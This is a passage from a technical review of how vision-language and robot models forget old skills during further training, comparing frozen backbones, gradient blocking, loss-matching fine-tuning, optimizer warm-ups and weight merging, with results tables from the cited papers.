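Other robotics groups have had better results with replay. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that training on image-text and robot data together avoided catastrophic forgetting. *Actions as Language* (2025) calls this kind of mixing the most common effective strategy, but says that finding a good ratio takes many training runs and tests on real robots. A single failure at one ratio is what we would expect if replay works but needs tuning.

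### A frozen copy beside a trainable one

TwinBrainVLA starts with two identical copies of a vision-language model, which Yu and colleagues call the left and right brain. It freezes the left copy and trains the right one without replay. Both receive the camera image and the instruction, and on a real robot the right copy also receives readings such as joint angles.

The copies are connected through attention, the operation by which a network combines information from different tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, then averages their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. The left copy does this only among its own tokens, exactly as before. In the right copy, each query $Q_R$ also meets the keys and values from the same layer of the left copy:

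$$K = [\,\text{sg}(K_L)\,;\,K_R\,], \qquad V = [\,\text{sg}(V_L)\,;\,V_R\,], \qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_R K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The semicolon joins two lists of tokens, and $d$ is the length of a key. The stop-gradient, sg, passes values forward unchanged but blocks gradients on the backward pass. An action head then turns the right copy's features into movements by flow matching, and the flow-matching loss trains both the head and the right copy. Freezing the left copy preserves its weights, so the stop-gradient only saves the computation of sending gradients through it.

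The frozen left copy keeps all its general skills, but so would a saved copy of the original model. The design is worthwhile only if access to the frozen copy helps the robot perform better. Yu and colleagues tested this in SimplerEnv, a simulator with four tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate, which the models had never seen in training.

| Model | Success with Qwen2.5-VL-3B (%) | Success with Qwen3-VL-4B (%) |
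|---|---|---|
| Single backbone | 52.5 | 55.2 |
| Two copies, both trained | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| Two copies, one frozen | 58.4 | 64.5 |

The extra weights can't explain the whole gain, because two trainable copies did worse than one frozen copy and one trainable copy. The pair of 4-billion-parameter models also beat a single Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 56.3 percent.

But the gains were very uneven across tasks. With Qwen3-VL-4B, about two thirds of the improvement came from putting an aubergine in a basket, where success rose from 54.2 to 79.1 percent. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, success on that task fell slightly, and nearly all the net gain came from stacking blocks. In RoboCasa, a simulator with 24 tabletop tasks, TwinBrainVLA averaged 54.6 percent success, compared with 47.8 percent for a single backbone with a flow-matching head.

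On a real robot arm, each model attempted each of three tasks 30 times. Adding the frozen copy raised successes from 22 to 28 for block colours seen in training and from 9 to 15 for a new colour. If general visual knowledge explained the improvement, we might expect a larger gain on the new colour, but 30 attempts are too few to tell. The third task was to put all the blocks in a box, which the model had not practised. The model with the frozen copy succeeded 3 times, and the single backbone never did.

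### Separate weights for text and images

The same idea can protect a language model that is learning to produce images. *LMFusion* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds a second set of weights for images to every layer of Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Both sets start as copies of Llama 3's original weights. Text tokens pass through the text weights and pieces of an image through the image weights, and the two kinds of token exchange information in the attention step. The text weights stay frozen while the image weights train on 380 million captioned pictures, partly with a diffusion loss, which teaches a network to remove noise from an image.

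A prompt without images never uses the new weights, so the model performs the same computation as Llama 3 and gets the same scores, including 60.0 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Transfusion, a model of similar size trained from scratch on equal amounts of text and image data, scored 51.0 percent. That gap is mostly due to Llama 3's far longer training on text, so it is weak evidence about the effect of separate weights.

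In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3 with and without separate weights, on 30 billion tokens each of text and captioned images. With one shared set of weights, the HellaSwag score dropped by 15 percent early on, then partly recovered but stayed 7 percent below the original. Half the tokens in this run were replay with the original loss, though the text was probably not Llama 3's own training data. This result is stronger evidence for separate weights than the failed mix in *TwinBrainVLA*, because the amounts of data and the learning rates are known.

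Lowering the shared weights' learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced the gap to 2 percent, but the model learned less about images. Freezing the shared weights preserved the language skills completely but harmed image learning even more, because only the small networks that convert images into tokens and back could still train. Shi and colleagues avoided this trade-off by adding separate image weights and freezing the text weights. This preserved the language skills and gave better image results than fully training the shared weights, with the same number of trainable weights.

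How the two sets of weights are connected also matters. In *X-Fusion*, Mo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared four designs based on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, all trained only on image-caption pairs. They scored the generated pictures by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Design | MMLU (%) | FID | Caption score |
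|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 32.2 | | |
| Shared weights | 25.0 | 19.10 | 30.2 |
| Trainable blocks added to frozen ones | 32.2 | 24.51 | 14.5 |
| Separate weights, joint attention | 32.2 | 20.22 | 30.9 |
| Two complete towers | 32.2 | 14.20 | 31.3 |

With shared weights, the model's MMLU score fell to chance. The other designs kept the original score because their language weights were frozen, but they varied widely in what they learned. Joint attention, which resembles LMFusion's design, produced slightly worse pictures than shared weights. Mo and colleagues attribute the two-tower design's success to greater flexibility. The image tower computes its own keys and values for the text, whereas joint attention uses those of the frozen language model.

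### Blocking gradients from the action head

Robot developers more often use partial separation, in which the backbone continues to learn but the action head's loss cannot change it. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) developed this method for the π0 family of robot models in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. They were concerned that because a new action head starts with random weights, its gradients could disrupt the backbone before the head had learned anything useful.

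Freezing the whole backbone would avoid this, but in their shirt-folding test a robot with a frozen backbone scored 0 percent. Its features did not contain enough information for controlling a robot. Driess and colleagues therefore train the backbone, with weights $\theta$, to predict FAST action tokens along with ordinary image-text data. The action head, with weights $\phi$, learns the same movements by flow matching from the backbone's keys and values $H_\theta$:

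$$L = L_{\text{next}}(\theta) + L_{\text{flow}}\big(\phi;\ \text{sg}(H_\theta)\big).$$

Here the backbone is trainable, so its protection comes from the stop-gradient. Each loss updates its own set of weights, so the developer no longer has to balance one loss against the other. The backbone can still forget, however, because learning the action tokens changes its weights. The image-text data, a form of replay, is meant to limit this forgetting.

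Driess and colleagues judged the result mainly by whether robots followed instructions. The ordinary π0 picked up a piece of rubbish when told to put a spoon in a bin. Blocking the gradient made robots follow instructions better than they did with π0 or with a model trained on both losses without the block or image-text data. But robots could also follow instructions well without the block once training included image-text data, so replaying that data seems to have prevented much of the same damage. *LabVLA*, which also blocks the gradient, reports that training the backbone directly on the flow-matching loss made its features less reliable.

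In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the block separately from the action tokens. They trained a driving model and two robot-arm models with and without the block, and with and without the action tokens, always including image-text data. The table shows how much of the route or task the models completed in simulation when the backbone and head trained together from the start.

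| Model | Action tokens | Gradient blocked (%) | Gradient allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Yes | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| Driving | No | 42.5 | 60.1 |
| π0.5, re-implemented | Yes | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| π0.5, re-implemented | No | 10.3 | 32.9 |
| MolmoAct2 | Yes | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| MolmoAct2 | No | 14.5 | 36.5 |

Blocking the gradient lowered performance in every paired comparison, usually by more when the backbone was not trained on action tokens. With neither the gradient nor action tokens, the backbone had no training signal for the features the movements required.

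The block didn't clearly protect language either. The driving model writes a short explanation of what it intends to do, and a separate model compares this with a reference. With action tokens, 64.7 percent of explanations passed with the block and 64.9 percent without it. Without action tokens, 56.6 percent passed with the block and 63.5 percent without it. These explanations are a narrow test, and Hancock and colleagues caution that the results do not establish whether the models kept their broader abilities.

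The results depend on the order of training. π0.5 and MolmoAct2 train the backbone on action tokens first and add the head later. When Hancock and colleagues did the same with the driving model, it completed 64.8 percent of the route with the block and 64.6 percent without it. They trained each version once, so small differences may be due to chance. This suggests that blocking does little harm in this staged recipe, but it doesn't show that blocking adds protection when training already includes replay.

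### Freezing only the lower layers

VLAct, the robot backbone from *Beyond Data Scaling*, uses a simpler division. During continued pre-training on robot data, its developers freeze the image encoder and the lower half of the language model's layers. They reason that the lower layers handle general visual and spatial information, while the upper layers deal more with the meaning of the task. After continued pre-training, they unfreeze the whole model and fine-tune it on a particular set of tasks.

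| Frozen during continued pre-training | Success on LIBERO-Plus (%) | Success on RoboTwin 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Image encoder | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| Image encoder and lower half of language layers | 82.6 | 80.5 |

Most of the benefit came from freezing the image encoder. These scores measure performance on robot tasks, so they are evidence that freezing produced a better starting point for those tasks, but not that the model kept its general skills. The final stage trains all the weights, so it could still erase any general skills the model did keep. VLAct also mixes image captions into its robot data. Removing the captions lowered success on LIBERO-Plus by 7.6 points, twice as much as training without freezing did.

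### The costs of separation

A frozen second copy of a 4-billion-parameter model takes up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. It less than doubles the memory needed for training, because frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer state. But the copy must process every new image and instruction, both in training and in use, and this extra computation can slow a robot that has to choose its movements quickly.

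Yu and colleagues tried to avoid this drawback by training a single backbone to reproduce the right copy's final features. It reached 58.4 percent in SimplerEnv, closing about a third of the gap in robot performance between the ordinary single backbone and the full pair. However, the finished model has no frozen part, so retention is no longer guaranteed.

LMFusion has twice as many parameters as Transfusion but needs the same computation per token, because each token uses only one set of weights. Adding another kind of data, such as sound, in the same way would require another set. Gradient blocking has a much smaller overhead. Driess and colleagues estimate that it adds about 20 percent to training computation, because the model predicts movements in two forms. They found that faster learning more than offset this, as π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance.

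Freezing also prevents the old weights from adapting to the new task. *NVLM* (2024), Nvidia's paper on its family of vision-language models, compares a frozen language model with one that trains on images while replaying high-quality text. Both approaches are meant to maintain text performance, but the frozen version did moderately worse on vision-language tasks. The frozen version with 72 billion parameters was only about as good as an unfrozen version half its size, and worse at tasks that involve reading text in images.

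Frozen language weights also cannot benefit from the new data. When Srivastava and colleagues trained Llama 2 on images, its language score rose slightly, and freezing the language weights would have prevented that gain.

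## The case for teaching the new task through the original loss

Another way to reduce conflict between old and new skills is to make the new task resemble the old one. Some researchers argue that models forget because fine-tuning usually differs so much from pre-training. It adds a new output layer, a new loss or tokens the model has rarely produced, and the weights must change a lot to fit them. If developers put the new task into a form the model was already trained on, smaller changes should be enough, and replaying old data should be unnecessary.

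In next-token prediction, the loss $-\log p$ pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The push is 0.1 when $p$ is already 0.9, but close to 1 when a developer represents a robot movement by a token the model almost never uses. Weaker pushes should move the weights less. But the damage to old skills also depends on the direction in which the weights move, and putting the new task in a familiar form doesn't control that direction.

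### Class labels written as captions

Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, tested the idea on CLIP. Developers who want CLIP to sort images into fixed categories usually add a classification layer with one vector $h_k$ per category, and train it together with the image encoder on the cross-entropy loss

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log\frac{\exp(h_y\cdot u)}{\sum_k \exp(h_k\cdot u)},$$

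where $u$ is the image vector and $y$ the correct category. The text encoder takes no part. Goyal and colleagues instead turned each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a hibiscus", and continued CLIP's contrastive training on the resulting pairs, updating both encoders. The finished model classifies an image as the original CLIP does, by finding the nearest caption. They call the method FLYP.

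They compared it with ordinary cross-entropy training and with LP-FT, which trains the classification layer alone before training the whole image encoder. They trained each model on one dataset, then tested it on similar images and on images that differed in some systematic way. For ImageNet, the differing images came from five collections that include sketches, artworks and objects at odd angles. For iWILDCam, which contains wildlife photographs, they came from other cameras. For FMoW, which contains satellite images, they came from other dates and places.

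| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet, shifted | iWILDCam | iWILDCam, shifted | FMoW | FMoW, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 58.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 81.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for iWILDCam, which uses F1 scores to account for both missed animals and false identifications. The shifted FMoW score is for the region where the model did worst.

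Only the shifted ImageNet test is much use for measuring forgetting, because CLIP already did poorly on the other two datasets before fine-tuning. Cross-entropy training lowered that score by 3.9 points, while FLYP raised it by 1.5. But LP-FT, which also uses cross-entropy, did as well as FLYP on this test, so much of the damage may come from starting with a poorly fitted classification layer. The test is also narrow, because its images show the same categories the model had just been trained on. A model could do well on it and still have become worse at recognising aircraft or reading text.

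Goyal and colleagues also averaged each fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original CLIP. The averaged cross-entropy model reached 82.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet and 61.3 percent on the shifted images, about as good as FLYP without averaging. FLYP with averaging reached 82.9 and 63.2 percent. Averaging can undo much of the damage from cross-entropy training, but it works better when the model was fine-tuned with the original loss.

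The researchers then changed one part of FLYP at a time. First they replaced the contrastive loss with cross-entropy over all the categories, while still using the captions and training both encoders. This lowered the iWILDCam score by 2 points on familiar cameras and 0.6 on new ones. Keeping the contrastive loss but freezing the text encoder lowered the two scores by 2.5 and 1.3 points. On ImageNet, using 80 different caption wordings worked no better than using one.

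Goyal and colleagues' oddest result came from PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images labelled either tumour or no tumour. With only two categories, many captions in each batch are correct for any given image, yet the contrastive loss counts all but the image's own caption as wrong. Removing these false contrasts lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, although it ought to have helped. They take this as a sign that the new training should match pre-training exactly, but leave open why the match matters so much.

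Roth and colleagues found the same advantage in training both encoders in FoMo-in-Flux, their benchmark of repeated CLIP updates. Freezing either encoder reduces the compute per step enough to allow many more steps within the same compute budget, but training both still gave a better balance between learning and retention.

### An adversarial version with web captions

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), named after the earlier paper, applies the idea to adversarial attacks. These attacks change an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a model misclassify it. The standard defence, TeCoA, uses cross-entropy to train CLIP's image encoder to correctly classify attacked ImageNet images, which are generated during training. This makes CLIP harder to fool but worse at classifying ordinary images.

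Xing and colleagues trained on attacked versions of a million captioned images from the web. They used CLIP's contrastive loss both to create the attacks and to train the image encoder, while keeping the text encoder frozen. The table gives average accuracy on 14 classification datasets that none of the methods trained on. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks.

| Training | Ordinary images (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
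|---|---|---|
| None | 62.03 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy, ImageNet labels (TeCoA) | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| Contrastive loss, ImageNet labels | 51.66 | 31.23 |
| Contrastive loss, web captions | 54.27 | 34.94 |

Switching to the contrastive loss while keeping the ImageNet labels made almost no difference. The gain came with the web captions, which Xing and colleagues chose because they resemble CLIP's own pre-training data. Their method is therefore closer to proxy replay than to teaching a new task without old data. When they trained on ImageNet pictures captioned with full descriptions from a vision-language model, the model resisted attacks better than with earlier methods, but not as well as with web data.

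Penalties for departing from the original model helped at least as much. Adding a KL penalty to TeCoA, partly to keep its outputs close to those of the original CLIP, raised accuracy on ordinary images to 54.25 percent, level with contrastive training on web captions. With a similar penalty on its image vectors, the web-caption method reached 57.50 percent, still 4.5 points below the original model.

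Matching pre-training more closely did not always help. With penalties on both outputs and image vectors, training the text encoder too, instead of freezing it, lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 55.84 to 53.81 percent. This is the opposite of what Goyal and colleagues found, perhaps because the attacks change only the images.

### Robot actions written as ordinary text

*Actions as Language* carries the idea over to robots. Its model, VLM2VLA, writes every movement as a list of numbers in ordinary text. The line "[0.007, -0.002, -0.045, 1.0]" moves the gripper 7 millimetres forward, 2 to the right and 45 down, and keeps it open. Before the numbers, the model writes the immediate subtask, such as "grasp the yellow pepper", and a rough plan, such as "move down and slightly forward". If $l$ is the subtask, $m$ the plan, $a$ the movement, $o$ the camera image and $I$ the user's instruction,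 the model learns

$$p(a,m,l \mid o,I) = p(l\mid o,I)\;p(m\mid l,o)\;p(a\mid m,l,o).$$

All three parts are text, so training continues with $L_{\text{next}}$ and needs no action head or special tokens.

The researchers started from recorded demonstrations in BridgeData V2, a public robot dataset. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 divide each recording into steps and describe them, which cost about $900. They also merged runs of tiny movements into larger ones, because the model otherwise tended to predict almost no movement. Then they trained Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 12 billion parameters, for one pass over the data with LoRA and without replaying any image-text data.

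A second version isolates the effect of the text format. It differs only in that Gemma's ten least likely tokens replace the digits 0 to 9. The table compares both versions with Gemma and other robot models on questions about images. OpenVLA started from the vision-language model Prismatic, and MolmoAct and π0.5 trained on image-text data as well as robot data.

| Model | University-level questions (MMMU) | Documents (DocVQA) | Charts (ChartQA) | Average of 11 tests |
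|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 46.0 | 80.6 | 55.1 | 63.9 |
| VLM2VLA | 42.7 | 78.4 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| VLM2VLA, rare tokens | 45.9 | 74.6 | 41.8 | 58.0 |
| Prismatic | 35.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA | 26.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| MolmoAct | 28.4 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| π0.5 | 24.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 10.6 |

VLM2VLA kept 93 percent of Gemma's average score, and at least 85 percent on every test. OpenVLA lost nearly everything. However, the models differ in size, starting point and training data, so the table doesn't establish that writing actions as text made the difference. MolmoAct and π0.5 normally receive images from several cameras, so the single-image tests may have put them at a disadvantage.

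The version with rare tokens is a much better comparison, and it kept 91 percent. Nearly all of the gap between the two versions comes from ChartQA, and without that test their averages differ by 0.1 points. Training a model to write rare tokens in place of digits might well interfere with reading numbers off a chart, but it did little harm elsewhere. *Actions as Language* therefore credits LoRA with most of the retention. It reports no run that combined text actions with full training, so we don't know whether the text format would protect a model without LoRA.

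The format mattered more for controlling the robot. The researchers ran over 800 trials with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, comparing both versions of VLM2VLA with OpenVLA and ECoT, a variant of OpenVLA that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Each model made 30 attempts at each of four tasks and 90 at a fifth. OpenVLA did best at the two most familiar tasks, lifting a carrot and putting it on a plate, probably because it had trained on far more robot data. VLM2VLA was close behind on those and did best at putting an aubergine in a pan and then lifting a toy fish.

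VLM2VLA's lead was clearest on the two tasks that needed knowledge from outside the robot data. One gave the instruction to pick up the carrot in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi, and the other required the robot to pick up the object above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum. On the Ash Ketchum task, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60 percent of attempts and the version of VLM2VLA with rare tokens in 30 percent, while OpenVLA and ECoT almost never succeeded. Both versions had kept similar general skills, so writing actions as text seems to have helped the model apply its knowledge to movement more than it helped preserve that knowledge.

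Controlling a robot through text is slow. VLM2VLA took a median of 6.1 seconds to generate one plan and set of movements, and once took 49 seconds. It also cannot rotate the gripper, and it relies on a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check whether each subtask has succeeded.

### Contrastive models that forget on their own data

A model can get worse when trained further with the same loss on the same data, so a mismatch between old and new training is not the only cause of forgetting. In *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP*, Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a CLIP model pre-trained on the DFN-2B collection of web images and captions, and trained it for one more pass over 12 million pairs from that collection. With two standard training programs, OpenCLIP and FastCLIP, its ImageNet accuracy fell below its starting value. The researchers do not call this catastrophic forgetting, a term they reserve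 for declines caused by a change in the data.

They trace the fall to information that is missing when training restarts. Adam, the usual optimizer, does not simply follow the gradient $g_t$ of the current batch. It keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square,

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

and moves each weight by roughly the learning rate times $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. A developer who downloads only the weights has to start these averages afresh. On the first step, Adam's usual correction for empty averages makes the ratio plus or minus one for almost every weight. Each weight then moves by the full learning rate, even if its gradient is tiny and mostly noise. In a well-trained model, most gradients are like that.

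Contrastive losses add a second difficulty. Each term divides by a sum over captions that should ideally cover the whole dataset. One batch gives only a rough estimate of this sum, and dividing by that estimate biases the gradient. FastCLIP therefore keeps a running estimate for every image and caption, and these estimates are missing at the start too.

For FastCLIP's algorithm, Mehta and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of steps that training needs to reach a nearly flat point of the loss. The bound is proportional to

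$$\Delta_0 + \frac{B}{n}M_0 + U_0.$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is how far the starting loss is above its minimum, $M_0$ is the squared error in the starting average of the gradient, $U_0$ is the error in the starting sums, $B$ is the batch size and $n$ is the size of the dataset. Pre-training has already made $\Delta_0$ small, so errors in the starting statistics can dominate the bound. The bound concerns training time and does not itself imply that accuracy will fall, so the diagnosis rests on experiments.

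The proposed remedy, TuneCLIP, begins with a warm-up of five passes through the data, during which it computes gradients and updates the running averages and sums but keeps the weights frozen. Five passes of normal training follow. The table shows results for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, further trained on the 12 million pairs. Retrieval means matching images with captions, and DataComp is an average over 38 varied datasets.

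| Further training | ImageNet and variants (%) | Retrieval (%) | DataComp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.67 | 57.46 | 56.26 |
| Original loss, no warm-up | 54.99 | 57.81 | 55.11 |
| TuneCLIP's loss, no warm-up | 54.91 | 58.64 | 54.49 |
| TuneCLIP's loss, Adam's averages restored | 59.48 | 63.70 | 58.56 |
| TuneCLIP's loss, averages and sums restored | 59.36 | 64.12 | 58.62 |

Restoring Adam's two averages turned a drop of about 3 points on ImageNet and its variants into a gain of nearly 2. The running sums added little. With momentum SGD, a simpler optimizer, a warm-up that gradually raised the learning rate worked less well than one that kept the weights frozen, scoring 54.65 percent on the same benchmarks compared with 57.99. Accumulating Adam's averages with frozen weights and batches twice as large came closer to the full method, at 58.27 percent. The full method took 8.6 hours on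 eight processors, compared with 5.5 for OpenCLIP.

TuneCLIP also departs from the original loss. With the warm-up alone, retrieval on new images could still decline as training continued, even while it improved on the training data. Mehta and colleagues blame captions that happen to fit several images. The usual loss keeps pushing an image away from another image's caption even when that caption describes it well. They replaced the difference in similarity $s_{ij}-s_{ii}$ between a wrong and a right caption with

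$$\max(0,\; s_{ij}-s_{ii}+\mu)^2,$$

which stops pushing once the right caption leads by a margin $\mu$, typically 0.1. This worked better on web data. On Flickr30k, which has cleaner, human-written captions, the usual loss did better.

The initial damage varies greatly between models. Without the warm-up, OpenCLIP lowered the DataComp score of a CLIP model from the research group LAION by only 0.2 points, but it lowered the score of Google's SigLIP by 14. Google pre-trained SigLIP with a sigmoid loss, and OpenCLIP uses the softmax loss described earlier, so part of SigLIP's fall may come from the change of loss. TuneCLIP's gains are smaller in stronger models. In a model with almost a billion parameters, accuracy on ImageNet and its variants rose from 71.8 to 73.2 percent, but retrieval fell by 1.0 point and DataComp by 0.4. Mehta and colleagues give no error bars for these differences.

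### What the loss formula leaves open

Mehta and colleagues kept the contrastive loss's temperature $\tau$ at the value it had after pre-training. When Roth and colleagues reset it from 0.01 to 0.1, the model lost zero-shot accuracy and learned slightly less. Higher values, up to 1.0, made both problems much worse.

A small calculation shows how much the temperature $\tau$ can matter. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with each of 100 others. With $\tau = 0.01$, the right caption gets a probability of 99.5 percent and the loss is 0.005. With $\tau = 0.1$, the same vectors give it a probability of 2.6 percent and a loss of 3.6. The model hasn't forgotten anything yet, but because the loss is now high, training starts to rearrange the vectors. Roth and colleagues cite earlier findings that high temperatures draw the image and text vectors together and quickly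 make them less useful. In terms of the earlier approximation, changing $\tau$ gives the loss a steep slope at weights where pre-training had left it almost flat.

Developers can avoid this kind of damage by carrying over the temperature and restoring the optimizer's averages. This does not prevent all forgetting, because the loss measures only the examples in the batch. In the C-CLIP experiments, further training on everyday photographs with CLIP's own loss lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20 points. A poor restart may account for some of that drop, but OpenAI's CLIP lost only about 3 points from a poor restart in Mehta and colleagues' tests.

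Keeping the original loss lets people use the model in the same way after training. FLYP still accepts any category that a user can describe in a caption, and VLM2VLA still answers in sentences. Neither adds a randomly initialized head, which could disrupt the backbone early in training. To protect against forgetting, however, VLM2VLA relied on LoRA, and the adversarial version of FLYP relied on web captions and penalties for departing from the original CLIP.

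## Whether a lost skill is erased or only hidden

A lower score alone does not show that a model has lost a skill. Training may have overwritten the features or facts the skill needs, in which case the model must learn them again. But they may still be in the weights, and the model may have stopped using them because, for example, it picked up a new style of answering. A few training examples, or just a different prompt, can then bring the skill back.

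Whether a skill is erased or only hidden affects what old data should be replayed. A small, varied sample may be enough to keep a skill usable. To keep facts from being erased, replay probably has to include those facts or closely related ones.

### Tests for hidden skills

The easiest test is to change the prompt or the form of the answer. A developer can reword the question, or compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" instead of reading the text it writes. If the right answer appears, the knowledge survived. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the knowledge was erased, since another prompt might have worked.

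A probe bypasses the model's answers altogether. The developer freezes the model, takes its internal features $f(x)$ for a picture $x$, and trains a simple classifier on them, such as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot f(x) + b),$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the picture contains, say, a dog, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only $w$ and $b$ change. A probe can pick up information that the model itself never uses, and with enough examples it can learn part of the task on its own. Its accuracy is therefore informative only next to that of the same kind of probe on the original model.

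The relearning test divides the number of training steps a model needs to regain its old score by the number it needed the first time. A ratio near one suggests that little of the skill survived, and a much smaller ratio suggests that a good deal of it did. The examples used for retraining must not contain the test answers, or the model may just be learning those answers afresh.

### Lost formats and new habits

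*SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) divides forgetting in vision-language models into two kinds. In superficial forgetting, the model answers in the wrong form. After training on questions with one-word answers, it may answer a multiple-choice question with a word instead of a letter, and after training to locate objects, it may answer with the coordinates of a box. In essential forgetting, the model answers in the right form but gets the content wrong, which the paper treats as a true loss of knowledge.

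Researchers trained a model on eight visual tasks in turn, without protection against forgetting. Accuracy averaged 65.9 percent when measured just after training on each task, and 35.5 percent after all eight. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, the model finished at 2.95 percent. Random guessing would score far higher, so most of that drop must come from answers in the wrong form. The model's final score on locating objects was zero, which is harder to interpret because a model that had lost the skill would also score about zero.

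To counter superficial forgetting, Chen and colleagues rewrite a tenth of each new dataset into four other answer styles, such as yes-or-no questions and short explanations. They use no old data and report that this substantially reduces the problem. *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) had already described a milder drift in style. After training on captions that mention text in pictures, a model described words on objects that had none. After training on short answers, its descriptions became shorter but stayed roughly correct.

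A model can also give a correctly formatted wrong answer because it still names the object in the picture instead of answering the question. Li and colleagues suspected this of their ImageNet model, which had got worse at knowledge questions about familiar pictures even with a low learning rate. To test this, they replaced one wrong option in each question with the correct name of the pictured object. A question about a bird's habitat, for example, would then have the bird's name as one of its four choices.

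| Model | Ordinary options (%) | With the object's name as a wrong option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before ImageNet training | 53.25 | 42.05 |
| After ImageNet training | 42.95 | 5.55 |

The original model sometimes chose the object's name too, but after training the model chose it so often that accuracy fell far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Answer format didn't cause these errors, since every prompt asked for a single letter. Chen and colleagues' definition would count them as essential forgetting, yet they show a habit of naming the object instead of answering the question. The test doesn't fully explain the first 10 points, however. The ordinary questions don't usually offer the object's name, so the model must have gone wrong some other way there, perhaps by choosing the option that seemed closest to the name.

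Li and colleagues then trained new versions in which half the examples came from another dataset. Adding flower pictures with the same naming question helped only slightly. Questions about text in images helped more, and the LLaVA instruction data, which contain many kinds of question, helped most. As the share of LLaVA data rose to 50 percent, accuracy on the knowledge questions improved markedly, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed within about a point of the level reached by training on ImageNet alone. Raising the share to 70 percent brought no further gain.

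These runs included the extra data from the start, so they show how to prevent the loss rather than how to reverse it. They still support the explanation that a habit of answering without reading the question hid the skill. Questions about printed text require the model to read the question before answering, but they teach it nothing about where animals live, so they could hardly replace erased knowledge.

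### The near-zero POPE score

Answers that were neither yes nor no may also explain why Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 0.04 percent on POPE after robot training, which Yu and colleagues took as a sign of catastrophic forgetting. They report a "POPE score" without saying whether it is accuracy or F1, or how they counted such answers.

If the score is accuracy, the most likely cause is that the scoring program could not parse the model's output. Guessing would score about 50 percent, and a model would need to interpret the images very accurately to get every answer wrong.

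If the score is F1, readable answers could also produce it. With "yes" as the answer to be detected,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct yeses, $FP$ the number of wrong yeses and $FN$ the number of wrong noes. Suppose half of a test's 9,000 questions have yes as the right answer, and the model says no to every question except one, which it correctly answers with yes. Its F1 score is $2/(2+4499)$, or 0.04 percent, while its accuracy is 50 percent. Such a model might have lost its vision, or might only have acquired a strong preference for one word.

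Either way, the score is poor evidence that robot training erased the model's ability to recognise objects. Yu and colleagues trained their main models on the movement loss alone, which has no term for text. If the POPE run used the same loss, nothing kept the backbone's features compatible with the layer that turns them into text. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", or probing the features for the presence of objects, would show whether the model had lost the ability to recognise objects or only the ability to answer in text.

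### Restoring language by merging weights

Another robot model, π0.5, seems to retain some ability to recognize objects after such training. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) asked π0.5 to describe scenes. It answered in fragments such as "Kitchen pan", while PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built from, wrote full sentences. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, PaliGemma scored 53.8 percent and π0.5 scored 8.2 percent. Many VQAv2 questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model could score higher than 8.2 percent by always answering "yes".

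Aissi and colleagues restored most of the lost performance by merging the two models' weights. For each layer, they took the difference between the robot model's weights and PaliGemma's and split it into simple components by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. They then kept a fraction $\alpha_k$ of each component:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_k \le 1.$$

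The layer matches PaliGemma's when every $\alpha_k$ is zero and the robot model's when every $\alpha_k$ is one. Training changed only these fractions, using captions that PaliGemma had written for robot camera images and movements that the robot model had predicted. KL penalties kept the merged model close to both originals. The last column of the table shows average success on three groups of simulated LIBERO tasks.

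| Model | VQAv2 (%) | Caption score (ROUGE-L) | Robot success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 33.6 | 0 |
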